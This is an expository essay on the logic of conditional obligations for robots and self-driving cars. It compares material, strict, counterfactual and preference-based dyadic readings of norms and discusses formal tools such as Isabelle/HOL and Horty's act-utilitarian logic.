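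Sensors can also fail. If the only input is that the user has asked, the compiled formula implies that the robot ought either to open the curtains or to keep them closed and explain, without settling which. If the input also shows that the user is highly distressed, the robot ought to open them whatever the user is wearing. The Prolog version instead treats anything it cannot prove as false. Without information about clothing or distress, it classes the user as undressed and calm, refuses, and gives undress as the reason. That errs on the side of privacy, but a designer should know that the two versions give different results here.

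### Reasoning backwards from "no duty"

The material conditional also allows contraposition. Since a and d together imply o, the absence of a duty to open the curtains implies that the user has not asked or is not dressed. This inference is sound as long as the rules include every reason a duty can lapse.

Suppose the user asks the robot to open the curtains, and a nurse tells the robot that it need not do so. If the robot records this as ¬o and has no information about clothing or distress, the formula implies that the user is undressed and not highly distressed. The robot then derives a duty to keep the curtains closed and to tell the user, who may be fully dressed, that it cannot open them while the user is undressed. If a sensor reports that the user is dressed, the knowledge base contains a contradiction, from which every duty follows.

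The robot avoids this as long as it distinguishes between failing to derive a duty and deriving that there is none. When o doesn't follow from the rules, the robot should not add ¬o to its knowledge base. The exercise robot's controller can't make this mistake because its instructions only run forwards. So with a fixed list, backward reasoning causes trouble only if the robot stores cancellations as facts, which is hard to avoid if users and nurses can waive its duties.

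### Robots that explain, learn or revise norms

A robot that explains its norms has to say which conditionals are true. Suppose a relative asks whether the robot ought to play music if the user falls. On the material reading, the answer is "yes" because the user has not fallen.

Grice defends the material conditional by arguing that conditionals with false conditions are true but can be misleading. If you know that John is in the pub, it is true but unhelpful to say that he is either in the pub or in the library. Your listener will assume that you don't know which, and will conclude that if he is not in the pub, he is in the library. On Grice's view, this conditional is also true, but you shouldn't assert it merely because you know that John is in the pub. By the same standard, the robot should tell the relative that the user has not fallen, which is more informative than the conditional.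 Designers could implement this by preventing the robot from asserting a conditional solely because its condition is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the problem concerns what we believe as well as what we say. In its example, taken from David Lewis, someone points at wholesome mushrooms and says "You won't eat those and live". The listener leaves them alone, so the remark is true but misleading. But a rule about what to assert does not explain why a person who is sure that nobody will eat the mushrooms can still reasonably reject "if you eat them, you will die", even in private.

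This matters for a robot that learns norms and holds them with varying confidence. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, I am 90% sure that Sue won't be offered a job, and I think there is only a 10% chance that she would decline an offer. The material conditional "if she is offered the job, she will decline" is then 91% likely, because there is a 90% chance of no offer and a 1% chance of an offer that she declines. Likewise, a robot that is 90% sure nobody will fall tonight must be at least 90% confident in every norm about what to do after a fall, including the norms its teachers would reject.

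Grice's defence does not help with denials either. Denying a material conditional implies that its condition is true, as with the rejected music rule. All three parts of the curtain rule include the user's request as a condition, so denying the whole rule implies that the user has asked.

Designers who revise a fixed list can delete a rule instead of denying it, and the exercise robot's controller lets them upload a new rule set while the robot is running. A robot that revises its own norms may also need to record that its users rejected a rule, so that it doesn't learn the rule again. That record must not imply anything about the users' behaviour. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to new norms during operation among the open problems for such agents, because the changes must not undo guarantees that engineers established beforehand.

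Nesting causes trouble when one conditional is the condition of another. The curtain rule instead has conditionals inside the "then" part of other conditionals, and import-export flattens these without harm. But consider "if it broke if it was dropped, it was fragile", said of a glass that someone had been holding above the floor. If nobody dropped the glass, "it broke if it was dropped" is vacuously true, so the whole sentence is false unless the glass was fragile. Norms with this form include safeguards that depend on what other rules the robot has, like the fault report in the earlier music example.

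Joint conditions cause a related problem. Suppose a robot ought to give a drug if both the nurse and the doctor approve. With material conditionals, this is equivalent to saying that either the robot ought to give the drug if the nurse approves, or it ought to give the drug if the doctor approves. The robot won't act on one approval, because the rule doesn't imply either of these conditionals by itself. But if an auditor asks whether one person's approval is enough, and the robot answers by checking which conditionals are true, the answer is always "yes". If someone has not approved, the conditional about that person is vacuously true, and if both have approved, both conditionals are true.

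The auditor and the relative can partly avoid the problem by leaving the day's observations out of the query. The curtain rule by itself implies that if a dressed user asks, the robot ought to open the curtains. It does not imply that if the user asks, the robot ought to play music, since that follows only once we add that nobody has asked. Leaving the observations out gives better answers because it tests a conditional in every situation the rules allow, not only in the actual one.

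However, a knowledge base usually contains permanent facts as well as rules. If it includes the fact that the building has no smoke alarm, every norm about what to do when the smoke alarm sounds still follows. The robot would also confirm norms that nobody wrote, such as a duty to open the curtains if a dressed user asks just after eye surgery.

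## Strict and counterfactual conditionals

When a robot leaves the day's observations out of a query, it tests a conditional in every situation its rules allow. A strict conditional builds this test into the norm. It is a material conditional that must hold in every possible situation in some range, a requirement logicians write as a box, □. The fallen-user rule becomes □(f → Oc), which means that in every situation in the range, either the user has not fallen or the robot ought to call for help.

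### The fallen-user rule in four situations

Suppose the duties in each situation are the ones the designers intend:

| Situation | Has the user fallen? | Ought the robot to call? | Ought it to play music? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In the armchair | no | no | no |
| 2. On the hall floor, alone | yes | yes | no |
| 3. On the bathroom floor, alone | yes | yes | no |
| 4. On the floor, with a nurse | yes | no | no |

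If the range is the first three situations and the first is the actual one, the material conditionals f → Oc and f → Om are both true in the actual situation. The strict conditional □(f → Oc) is also true, because the robot ought to call in situations 2 and 3. But □(f → Om) is false, because in situation 2 the user has fallen and the robot has no duty to play music. The truth values of the strict conditionals don't change when the user falls or gets up, as long as the range stays the same, which is what we want from statements about which norms exist.

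The strict conditional also makes it safe to reject a norm. If the design team records ¬□(f → Om), this implies only that in some situation in the range the user has fallen and the robot need not play music, not that the user has actually fallen. If a designer enters the opposed pair □(f → Oc) and □(f → O¬c), together they are equivalent to □¬f, which means that the user *cannot* fall. If the software also has a record that a fall is possible, it can detect the mistake before anyone gets hurt.

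A conditional norm is still vacuously true if no situation in the range considered satisfies its condition. For example, any norm about what to do when the smoke alarm sounds is vacuously true if the range covers only a flat without a smoke alarm.

### One exception refutes the rule

Suppose we add situation 4, where a nurse is already looking after the fallen user. The robot has no duty to call in that situation, so □(f → Oc) is false. It is false even when the user is lying alone in the hall, so the robot can't use it to derive a duty there.

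The underlying problem is that strict conditionals allow the condition to be strengthened, from "A is obligatory given C" to "A is obligatory given C and D". If the robot ought to call in every situation with a fall, it ought to call in every situation with a fall and a nurse. *The Problem of Conditional Obligation* (DeCew, 1978) gives a counterexample. If Smith has borrowed $50 from Jones, Smith ought to pay Jones $50. But if Smith has borrowed it and Jones has forgiven the loan, Smith no longer has to pay. DeCew raises this against the material conditional, whether the obligation operator takes wide or narrow scope, and adding a necessity operator to make the conditional strict does not answer it.

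In *On Chisholm's Paradox*, Mott (1973) first tries the strict conditional and then gives it up because it is too inflexible. In Mott's version of the paradox, Jones robs Smith, and one of the norms is that if Jones does not rob Smith, Jones ought not to be punished. Mott finds that the strict reading has the flavour of a moral principle, "albeit an inflexible one". But Jones might murder Smith instead of robbing him, and would then still deserve punishment. The mere possibility of this makes the strict norm false.

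One could reply that the norm has an unstated clause, "other things being equal". Mott answers that we would have to describe in general all the circumstances in which the condition creates the duty to write this clause out, and nobody can do that. Robot designers face the same task when they add exceptions to a fixed rule list. The task is more urgent with strict conditionals, because a forgotten exception can cause trouble before it occurs, which doesn't happen with material conditionals. If a designer enters the fallen-user rule as a strict conditional, and also enters that a fall with a nurse present is possible and creates no duty, the entries contradict each other even if no nurse ever comes.

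### Choosing the range

A designer can try to save the rule by leaving situation 4 out of the range. Suppose the robot works only at night, when the user is always alone, in a flat without a smoke alarm. The range could cover whatever is logically possible, whatever the laws of physics allow, or whatever this robot could meet on its shifts. The designers have adopted the first norm below and rejected the other two.

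| Norm, read strictly | Logically possible | Physically possible | Reachable by this robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the user has fallen, call for help | false | false | true |
| If the smoke alarm sounds, play music | false | false | true, vacuously |
| If the user floats to the ceiling, play music | false | true, vacuously | true, vacuously |

None of the three ranges gives the right answer for every norm. Narrowing the range can only remove counterexamples, so the step that makes the adopted rule true also makes some rejected rules true. Another drawback of the reachable range is that a norm's truth depends on the equipment in the flat. Installing a smoke alarm makes the second norm false, even though the rules have not changed. This is still better than having a norm's truth depend on the user's posture, since designers usually know what equipment a flat has.

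The table assumes that the duties in each situation stay fixed while the range changes, but Mott gives a reason to doubt this. If we ought to do what happens in the best worlds that could come next, our duties depend on which worlds we count as possible. Suppose Jones ought to put a pound in a charity's collecting box. In the best *logically* possible next world, manna rains on the hungry and Jones keeps the pound, so the duty disappears. If we consider only worlds we can practically reach, Jones has the duty, but it is no longer true that nobody ought to be starving, because we can't bring that about. Mott concludes that "ought" has as many senses as "possible".

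For the care robot, the best logically possible outcome of a fall is that the user's hip heals at once and nobody needs to call. The designer should therefore choose the ideal outcomes from those the robot can bring about, even if the rule covers a wider range. Mott's logic allows this because it requires only that the ideal worlds lie within the range. That requirement yields the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it also makes anything unavoidable obligatory. For example, if the robot's battery runs out before dawn in every situation in the range, the logic implies that it *ought* to run out.

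Engineers often use strict conditionals without calling them that. Temporal logic describes a system's behaviour as a run, which is a sequence of moments. "Always, if the user has fallen, the robot calls for help" is true of a run if f → c holds at every moment in it, so it is a strict conditional that ranges over those moments. This works well as a test of compliance, though the robot passes vacuously if nobody falls.

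"Always" works less well when the conditional contains a duty, as in "always, if the user has fallen, the robot ought to play music". At breakfast, this is true if the user doesn't fall that day, but false if the user will fall at three o'clock. Whether the robot has a music rule in the morning would then depend on what happens in the afternoon. We can avoid this by requiring the conditional to hold throughout every run the robot could go through, but this again limits it to situations the robot can reach. If no possible run contains a fall, every norm about what to do after a fall is true, which is why engineers have tools that look for conditions no run can satisfy.

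### The closest situations

Mott's preferred solution is the counterfactual conditional, in a logic that David Lewis developed. "If C were the case, A would be obligatory", written C □→ OA, is true if, of the situations where C holds, the ones most similar to the actual situation are ones where A is obligatory. If several situations tie for most similar, A has to be obligatory in all of them.

Suppose again that the user is alone in the armchair. A fall in the hall or the bathroom would change little else, whereas a fall with a nurse present would also require a visitor. The closest situations with a fall are therefore 2 and 3, so f □→ Oc is true even though situation 4 is possible. The closest situation where f and n ("a nurse is present") both hold is situation 4, so (f ∧ n) □→ Oc is false. Strengthening the condition is therefore no longer valid, and the rule can be true without stating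 its exception.

Counterfactuals also make it easier to choose the range of situations. Since remote situations can't refute an everyday norm, the designer can include everything logically possible. All three norms in the last table then get the right truth value. In the closest situations where the user falls, it is night and the user is alone, so the robot ought to call. In the closest situation where a smoke alarm sounds, somebody has installed an alarm, and the robot has no duty to play music. It also has no such duty in the closest situation where the user floats to the ceiling.

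Counterfactuals can still be vacuously true. According to Mott, if no world even remotely like ours satisfies the condition, every counterfactual with that condition is true, including a norm and its opposite. Mott does not find this awkward. It matters to a designer only if the cut-off for "remotely like ours" excludes emergencies that the robot should be ready for. If the range of worlds is as wide as possible, only contradictory conditions make counterfactuals vacuously true.

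But the counterfactual has two problems that the strict conditional does not. The first arises when the condition is true. Every situation is closest to itself, so when C and OA both hold, C □→ OA is true even if they are unrelated. Suppose the user falls on a night when the robot ought to take out the bins. The counterfactual "if the user has fallen, the robot ought to take out the bins" is then true, though no designer wrote that norm. The strict version is false because the user could have fallen on a night when the robot had no duty to take out the bins.

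The second drawback is that the counterfactual's truth depends on the actual situation. Suppose the robot also works some afternoons, and a nurse is visiting. The closest situation with a fall is now situation 4, so f □→ Oc is false until the nurse leaves. That is the right answer about what the robot's duty would be if the user fell now, but the wrong one about whether the rule exists, because the designers did not repeal the rule when the nurse arrived.

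Somebody also has to specify which situations count as close, and Mott says little about this beyond a few formal conditions. For a robot, this specification is a substantial part of the work, because how situations are ranked by closeness determines which exceptions a rule allows.

### The broken promise again

With "ought" in narrow scope, strict and counterfactual conditionals pass the same three of the four tests from the promise example. They make the four sentences consistent and independent, and they let you conclude that you ought to apologise once you have broken the promise. Both fail the last test because they still yield the pragmatic oddity, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows for the counterfactual version.

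The strict version is consistent only if duties can differ from one situation to another. Mott proves this for the robbery, and the same argument works for the promise. Suppose that whatever is obligatory here is obligatory in every situation in the range. You have broken the promise, so you ought to apologise here, and therefore in every other situation too. But in any situation where you keep the promise, you ought *not* to apologise. So the range contains no situation where you keep it, and breaking it is unavoidable. In Mott's logic, whatever is unavoidable is obligatory, so you ought to break the promise, which contradicts your duty to keep it.

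This rules out an otherwise attractive definition from Kanger, whose reading of "ought" made Prior's paradox harmless. He counted an act as obligatory if a fixed moral code entails it. Mott shows that combining this definition with the strict conditional makes the four sentences inconsistent. A designer will have the same problem if they define a robot's duties as whatever one unchanging description of an ideal world entails.

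Critics have raised several objections to the counterfactual version. One is that "if you do not keep your promise" differs grammatically from "if you were not to keep your promise". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as inconclusive, and it should matter even less to robot designers, who can choose their own wording.

James Tomberlin raises a second objection, about scope. If "it ought to be that, if you keep the promise, you do not apologise" is formalised as O(k □→ ¬a) while the other norm stays ¬k □→ Oa, Chisholm's contradiction returns, because a counterfactual implies the corresponding material conditional. Giving both norms wide scope removes the contradiction but makes the norm about breaking the promise look false. In an ideal world you keep your promise and don't apologise, and in the closest world to that one where you break it, you presumably still don't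 apologise. This is a good reason to avoid wide scope here, but it does not affect the narrow-scope version.

The most serious objection is that both conditionals allow factual detachment without restriction. On Monday it may be true that you will break your promise on Friday. DeCew argued in 1981 that it does not follow that you ought to apologise, because you can still keep the promise, and if you do, you should not apologise. On this view, a condition must be settled, not merely true, before it creates a duty. DeCew's earlier dissertation concluded that changing the conditional alone could not solve the problems of conditional obligation, and that an adequate theory probably needs an open future. *Conditional Obligation*, a 1983 dissertation, also argues against Mott's unrestricted detachment.

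### Counterfactuals in a robot's moral reasoning

Selmer Bringsjord's group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has built counterfactuals into software for moral reasoning. The group uses the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* (Bringsjord and Giancola, 2019) presents a robot architecture with four layers of ethical reasoning. The lowest layer makes quick, shallow checks, the second looks for analogies with past decisions, the third uses the calculus, and the top layer adds conditional logic to the calculus.

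They justify the top layer by saying that the material conditional is "notoriously inexpressive". Their example is "If the robot had been more empathetic, Officer Smith would have thrived", which is vacuously true as a material conditional. They add that conditional branching in ordinary programming languages relies only on the material conditional. This seems to overstate the similarity, since a program instruction whose condition is false does nothing, as in the exercise robot's controller.

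Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, also object to the material conditional's vacuous truths. They needed a better conditional for the doctrine of double effect, which allows some actions with both good and bad effects. The action must not be forbidden, it must do enough good on balance, and the agent must neither intend the harm nor use it as a means. In their version, the agent must also wish to be in a different situation and believe that, if it were, it would not perform the action. If that belief used a material conditional, an agent that knows it is facing the dilemma would meet the belief requirement simply because it knows that it is not in a different situation, even if it would have done the harm there too.

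Govindarajulu and Bringsjord reject possible worlds, partly because they think some conceptions of them are inconsistent. They define the counterfactual by what the system can prove. "If φ were the case, ψ would be" is provable if some set of the system's premises is consistent with φ and, together with φ, implies ψ. It is also provable whenever φ is self-contradictory, so counterfactuals with impossible conditions still hold vacuously.

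In one of their examples, the premises are that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human. To prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would not be human, the system keeps the first premise and drops the second. But the rule as stated also lets the system keep the second premise and drop the first, and so prove that if Socrates were not mortal, he would still be human.

The same can happen with norms. Suppose a robot's premises are the rule f → Oc and two facts about this afternoon, that the user has not fallen and that the robot has no duty to call. The robot can prove from the rule that if the user fell, it ought to call, and from the second fact alone that if the user fell, it would have no such duty. To prevent this, a designer would have to give adopted rules priority over temporary facts.

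The search for suitable premises takes time because in the worst case the program has to try every subset. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on 16 problems with 2 to 15 premises. Proving a correct counterfactual took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with 0.17 seconds for an absurd material conditional with the same false condition. Absurd counterfactuals, which the program should fail to prove, took 19.7 seconds on average and up to two minutes, mostly because of timeouts. Deriving the belief required by double effect took 8.4 seconds.

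The group, however, wrote the norms themselves with the calculus's dyadic "ought" operator, which has its own place for a condition, rather than with the counterfactual. A theorem in the paper connects the operator to the counterfactual. If a robot has a duty under some condition and believes it has that duty, the system can prove that the robot would do its duty if it believed the condition held. Applied to the fallen-user rule, this counterfactual is about the robot's behaviour, and it relies on the calculus's assumption that agents always carry out their intentions.

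## Obligation in the best cases where the condition holds

The best-known semantics for a dyadic "ought" like the one in Bringsjord's calculus ranks possible worlds from better to worse, and O(A|C) is true when A holds in all the best worlds among those where C holds. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent 2021) traces this definition to work by Sven Danielsson and Bengt Hansson in 1968 and 1969. David Lewis and Bas van Fraassen developed variants in the early 1970s, and Lennart Åqvist later added operators for necessity and possibility.

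Standard deontic logic only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A ranking also compares the unacceptable worlds with each other, which is what contrary-to-duty norms need. Once you have broken a promise, you can no longer reach an ideal world, but apologising is still better than not apologising.

### The promise example, ranked

The promise example has four kinds of world, and this ranking has the same structure as the one Parent gives for Chisholm's original story:

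| World | Do you keep the promise? | Do you apologise? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | best |
| 2 | yes | yes | middle |
| 3 | no | yes | middle |
| 4 | no | no | worst |

We can now check the four sentences:

- **O(k), you ought to keep the promise.** There is no condition, so we compare all four worlds. You keep the promise in world 1, the best of them, so the norm is true.
- **O(¬a|k), if you keep it, you ought not to apologise.** You keep the promise in worlds 1 and 2. World 1 is better, and you don't apologise there, so the norm is true.
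- **O(a|¬k), if you do not keep it, you ought to apologise.** You break the promise in worlds 3 and 4. World 3 is better, and you apologise there, so the norm is true.
- **¬k, you do not keep it.** This is true in worlds 3 and 4.

All four sentences are true in worlds 3 and 4, so they are consistent. They are also independent. Swapping worlds 3 and 4 in the ranking makes only O(a|¬k) false, swapping worlds 1 and 2 makes only O(¬a|k) false, and moving world 3 to the top makes only O(k) false. The fact ¬k is false in world 1 under any ranking. You do not apologise in the best world, so O(k ∧ a) is false and the pragmatic oddity doesn't arise.

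### What happens when the condition is false

If you keep the promise, world 1 is the actual one, and the material conditional would make every norm about broken promises true. But O(¬a|¬k), which requires you *not* to apologise for a broken promise, is still false. The ranking is the same whichever world is actual, so world 3 is still the best world where you break the promise.

The same goes for the fallen-user rule. If the robot calls for help in all the best worlds with a fall, and plays music in only some of them, then O(c|f) is true and O(m|f) is false, even while the user sits in the armchair. This holds even if falls ought not to happen, because the dyadic operator, unlike the wide-scope form, depends on the best worlds *with* a fall, however bad they are.

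A team can also reject the music rule without implying that anyone has fallen or that falling is permissible. The rejection, ¬O(m|f), implies that a fall is possible and that the robot plays no music in at least one of the best worlds with a fall.

O(A|C) can still be true when nobody has adopted that norm. One of Åqvist's axioms is O(C|C), so given that the user has fallen, it ought to be that the user has fallen. O(c|f) also implies that, given a fall, the robot ought to call for help or play music. These extra norms don't depend on a false condition, and they are less dangerous than the earlier ones because they never require the opposite of an adopted rule.

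### From a conditional norm to a duty to act

The semantics does worst on the test of whether it gives a usable duty after the violation. We cannot derive O(a) from O(a|¬k) and ¬k. O(¬a) remains true even after you break the promise, because you do not apologise in the best of the four worlds. Likewise, the care robot that missed the eight o'clock pill would still have an unconditional duty not to alert the nurse.

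The robot at least has the right conditional norm, that if it misses the delivery, it ought to alert the nurse, but it also needs a procedure for acting on that norm. Åqvist's systems suggest one, because they include an operator □ for what is "settled as true". If □C and O(A|C) are both true, so is O(A), because C then holds in every world and the best C-worlds are the best worlds. A robot could therefore delete the worlds it can no longer reach. Once it is too late to deliver the pill, only worlds 3 and 4 remain, and the robot alerts the nurse in the better one.

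In these systems, whatever is settled also counts as obligatory, so after the deletion it ought to be that the robot did not deliver the pill. The robot should therefore record the violation before it deletes anything.

### Where the ranking comes from

Designers have to supply the ranking, but they can't rank the worlds by hand, because the six variables of the curtain rule already allow 64 combinations of truth values and twenty would allow more than a million. They could instead generate the ranking from a list of rules by counting how many rules each world breaks. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent, 2026) discusses and refines this familiar method. In the promise example, world 1 breaks no rule, worlds 2 and 3 break one each, and world 4 breaks two, which gives the ranking in the table. An advantage of this method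 is that it ties the truth of a norm to the rulebook. A rejected music rule is not on the list, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Exceptions cause trouble, however. Suppose the robot ought to call for help if the user has fallen, but ought *not* to call if the user has fallen and a nurse is present. In the last column below, a broken rule does not count if the robot is obeying a more specific rule that overrides it.

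| World with a fall | Rules broken | Rules broken, allowing for overrides |
|---|---|---|
| User alone, robot calls | 0 | 0 |
| User alone, robot does not call | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse present, robot does not call | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse present, robot calls | 1 | 1 |

With the simple count, the two worlds with a nurse are tied, so the exception is false. We could break the tie by treating the more specific rule as more important. Both norms are then true, but the user is alone in the best world with a fall, so given a fall, there ought to be no nurse present. Any ranking that makes both norms true has the same result, provided there is a best world with a fall.

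John Horty raised this objection with rules of etiquette. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if someone serves you asparagus, you ought to. On the best-worlds definition, the two norms imply that nobody ought to serve you asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception".

The last column, which follows a method by James Delgrande, no longer forbids the nurse. But two worlds are tied for best, and the robot calls in only one of them, so the general rule O(c|f) is false. Parent points out that this is a problem for checking compliance, because the check assumes that the obligation holds. His solution keeps Delgrande's count for goodness and adds a second ranking, of how *normal* each world is. This second ranking comes from a separate list of what normally holds, which for the care robot could include that a user who falls is normally alone.

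Even without an exception, we can't freely strengthen the condition in the classical semantics. For example, O(c|f) doesn't imply that the robot ought to call if the user has fallen and it is raining. In Åqvist's strongest system, the inference needs the extra premise that rain is permitted given a fall, and a designer would need a similar premise for every other irrelevant circumstance. Parent instead lets the agent strengthen conditions by default and withdraw the conclusion if it conflicts with other information.

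### When there is no best world

If no world satisfies C, there are no best C-worlds, so O(A|C) is vacuously true for every A. If the designers rank only situations in a flat without a smoke alarm, every norm about the alarm is true, as with the strict conditional.

One remedy is to rank every logically possible combination of facts, so that only norms with contradictory conditions are vacuously true. But if worlds are ranked by how well things turn out, the best world with a fall is one where the user's hip heals at once, and the norm may not require the robot to call for help. Ranking worlds by the number of broken rules avoids this problem, because a robot that must call after a fall breaks a rule by not calling, even if the hip heals.

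Another remedy is to require that the condition be possible, by writing ◇C ∧ O(A|C), where ◇ means "in some world". Every norm with an impossible condition is then false, including any that the designers adopted. *Deontic modality based on preference* gets a similar result by defining A as obligatory given C if "C and A" is strictly preferable to "C and not A". Under this definition, an impossible condition creates no duties. The definition also removes the odd norm O(C|C), because it allows only contingent propositions in conditional obligations. For a robot, having no norms about impossible situations is probably less harmful than having contradictory ones, but a designer can't tell from either result whether anyone adopted a rule.

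Sometimes there is no best world even though the condition is possible. Suppose a faster call for help is always better, and there is no limit on how fast it can be. Then for every world where the robot calls after a fall, there is a better one where it calls in half the time. None of them is best, so every norm about falls is true, including the music rule. A deadline can prevent this if every call within four minutes counts as equally good.

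Most logicians exclude such cases with the *limit assumption*, which says roughly that every possible condition has best worlds. Lewis rejected this assumption and changed the definition so that O(A|C) is true if A holds in some C-world and in every C-world at least as good as that one. For the fallen user, we can pick a world where the robot calls after one minute. The robot also calls in every world with a fall that is at least as good, so O(c|f) is true. The music rule is false as long as there are always equally good or better worlds without music. Lewis still counts O(A|C) as true when no world satisfies C, but a designer could delete that clause.

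Groups can also produce rankings without a best world. If a nurse, a doctor and the user's daughter vote on three ways to respond to a fall, majorities may prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Parent describes a fix that treats all the worlds in such a cycle as tied.

Finally, the designers may not have compared two responses, and the result then depends on which of two definitions of "best" logicians use. If a best world must be at least as good as every rival, neither of two incomparable worlds is best, and with no best world every norm is vacuously true. If a best world only needs to have no better rival, both are best, and the robot ought to do whatever they have in common. The second definition is therefore safer for an unfinished ranking.

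### Åqvist's system E in a proof assistant

Designers can use software to check all this. Parent and Benzmüller (2024), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded Åqvist's weakest system, E, and several extensions in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs in higher-order logic. They represent each sentence as a property that worlds can have, and define O(A|C) as "every best C-world has property A". Designers can then test claims about obligations with general-purpose tools such as Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for counterexamples.

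Isabelle checked the whole file, with 82 problems, in 1 minute and 50 seconds on an Apple M1 computer. It proved that if a condition is possible but creates two contradictory duties, everything is obligatory under that condition on the best-worlds definition. No world can satisfy both duties, so there are no best worlds. This result doesn't hold on Lewis's definition, for which Nitpick found a counterexample with only two worlds.

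Nitpick's counterexamples are probably the most useful part for a designer. If a norm doesn't follow from a set of rules, Nitpick can show a small ranking in which the rules are true and the norm is false. When Sledgehammer succeeds, its output is harder to learn from because it lists the definitions used but not the derivation.

Parent and Benzmüller also tested an argument from Derek Parfit's work on population ethics. Population A consists of people with very good lives. A+ adds people whose lives are less good but worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, and its average well-being is slightly higher. It seems plausible that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+, and that A is better than B.

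Parent and Benzmüller express these comparisons as obligations by defining "A is at least as good as B" as "A is permitted, given A or B". If a best world has to be at least as good as every alternative, and the ranking of worlds is transitive, the three judgements contradict each other. They become consistent if only *strict* betterness has to be transitive. If a best world only needs to have no better alternative, the judgements are consistent with full transitivity, but only if an endless series of better and better worlds is allowed. They call this solution questionable because contradictory duties would then make everything obligatory.

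Other researchers have tried to explain why a norm does or doesn't follow. Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2022), in *Dyadic obligations*, present a proof method for system E that can also produce counterexamples, and use it to explain a contrary-to-duty paradox. Parent's CV (2026) lists a 2025 conference paper with Istenič Urh and Ciabattoni on explanations in Åqvist's systems, and a project on "utilitarian conditional oughts" that runs until 2028.

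### Obligations of self-driving cars

A robot chooses actions rather than worlds, and the outcome also depends on other agents. *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021) therefore uses Horty's logic of dominance act utilitarianism. At each moment, an agent has several possible actions, and each action leaves open one or more *histories*, which are complete courses of events with numerical values. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and the reverse is not true. An action is optimal if no other action dominates it. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

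For an obligation conditional on C, we keep only the actions that could still lead to a history where C holds, and compare them only on those histories. The agent ought to see to it that A, given C, if every optimal action in this comparison guarantees A.

Suppose a car has to choose now between moving aside and staying in its lane, and an ambulance may or may not come up behind it. The histories have these values:

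| | An ambulance comes | No ambulance comes |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves aside | 8 | 3 |
| The car stays in its lane | 1 | 10 |

Neither action dominates the other over the whole table, so both are optimal and the car has no unconditional duty to move aside. The material conditional "if an ambulance comes, the car ought to move aside" is therefore false in the histories where an ambulance comes. It is vacuously true in the other histories, and so is "if an ambulance comes, the car ought to stay in its lane".

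For the dyadic obligation, we look only at the column where the ambulance comes. Moving aside scores 8 and staying scores 1, so, given that an ambulance comes, the car ought to move aside and has no duty to stay. Both answers hold in all four histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that their conditional obligation compares only the histories that satisfy the condition, while an "ought" in the consequent of a material conditional compares all of them.

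This approach works only for conditions about the future. The user's current position is the same in every history that starts now. If the user is in the armchair, no available action leads to a history where the user is on the floor now, so there are no actions to compare and every norm with that condition is vacuously true again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas exclude such conditions from their algorithm as trivial. A designer could rephrase the fallen-user rule as "if the user falls within the next hour", which only some histories satisfy.

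They applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. They left out two of the six rules as too vague to formalise, and found problems in the rest of the proposal. One rule is "Right-of-way is given, not taken". Under the obvious formalisation, a car ought either not to proceed or to have every other car give way. A car that is sliding on a wet road and can't help proceeding then has a duty to make every other car give way. They replaced this with a duty to ensure that, whenever the car doesn't have the right of way, it doesn't proceed. This version still has a material conditional inside the "ought", and the same proof seems to apply, because a car that can't stop can comply only by having the right of way.

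Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also criticise the principle that a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and other cars. A driver who brakes repeatedly, for example, may cause the car behind to brake and be hit by a third car. They represent the principle as allowing a car not to refrain from facilitating such accidents. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing, so the principle allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. The conclusion is plausible, but the proof covers fewer cases than their examples suggest, because "seeing to it" in this logic means guaranteeing the result, and repeated braking rarely guarantees a crash.

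Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote a program that checks whether a controller has a given obligation, rather than whether it complies. They tried it on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. Because another driver can always hit the car, the controller has no obligation to avoid collisions forever, except in the state where it stays off the highway. It has no such obligation even given that no collision ever happens. In Åqvist's systems, by contrast, O(A|A) is an axiom. The difference arises because Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use the condition to choose the best actions, but require those actions to guarantee the result in all their histories, including the ones where the condition fails.

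In a modified version, the other car usually avoids collisions, and the controller can reach a point after merging where it chooses whether to yield to other traffic. With the original values, yielding is the only optimal action there, so the controlled car ought to avoid a collision in the next step. Changing the values so that not yielding is also optimal permits the car to drive aggressively and removes its duty to avoid the collision. An engineer who adjusts these values to keep traffic moving could therefore remove a safety norm without editing any rule.

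## Treating norms as rules with exceptions

On the accounts so far, a conditional norm is a sentence made true by the facts, a range of situations or a ranking of worlds, so an engineer can remove a norm from a self-driving car by changing the value of an outcome. The alternative is to store each norm as an explicit rule that produces a duty when its condition holds and otherwise does nothing. The fallen-user rule then exists, and the music rule doesn't, because the designers listed only the first. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) defend this approach, holding that deontic semantics should centre on norms rather than ideality or preference.

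### Can a norm be true?

Part of the case for this approach is Jørgensen's dilemma, a puzzle that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen published in 1938. In a valid inference, the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false, so premises and conclusions have to be the kind of thing that can be true or false. Commands don't seem to be true or false, yet people seem to infer commands from other commands. If someone orders you to open a door, and you can't open it without unlocking it, you will probably conclude that you should unlock it.

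Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?* explains why commands lack truth values by considering what is at fault when words and the world don't match. If I say that the door is open when it is shut, my statement is wrong. But if I tell you to open the door and you leave it shut, your behaviour is wrong, not my command.

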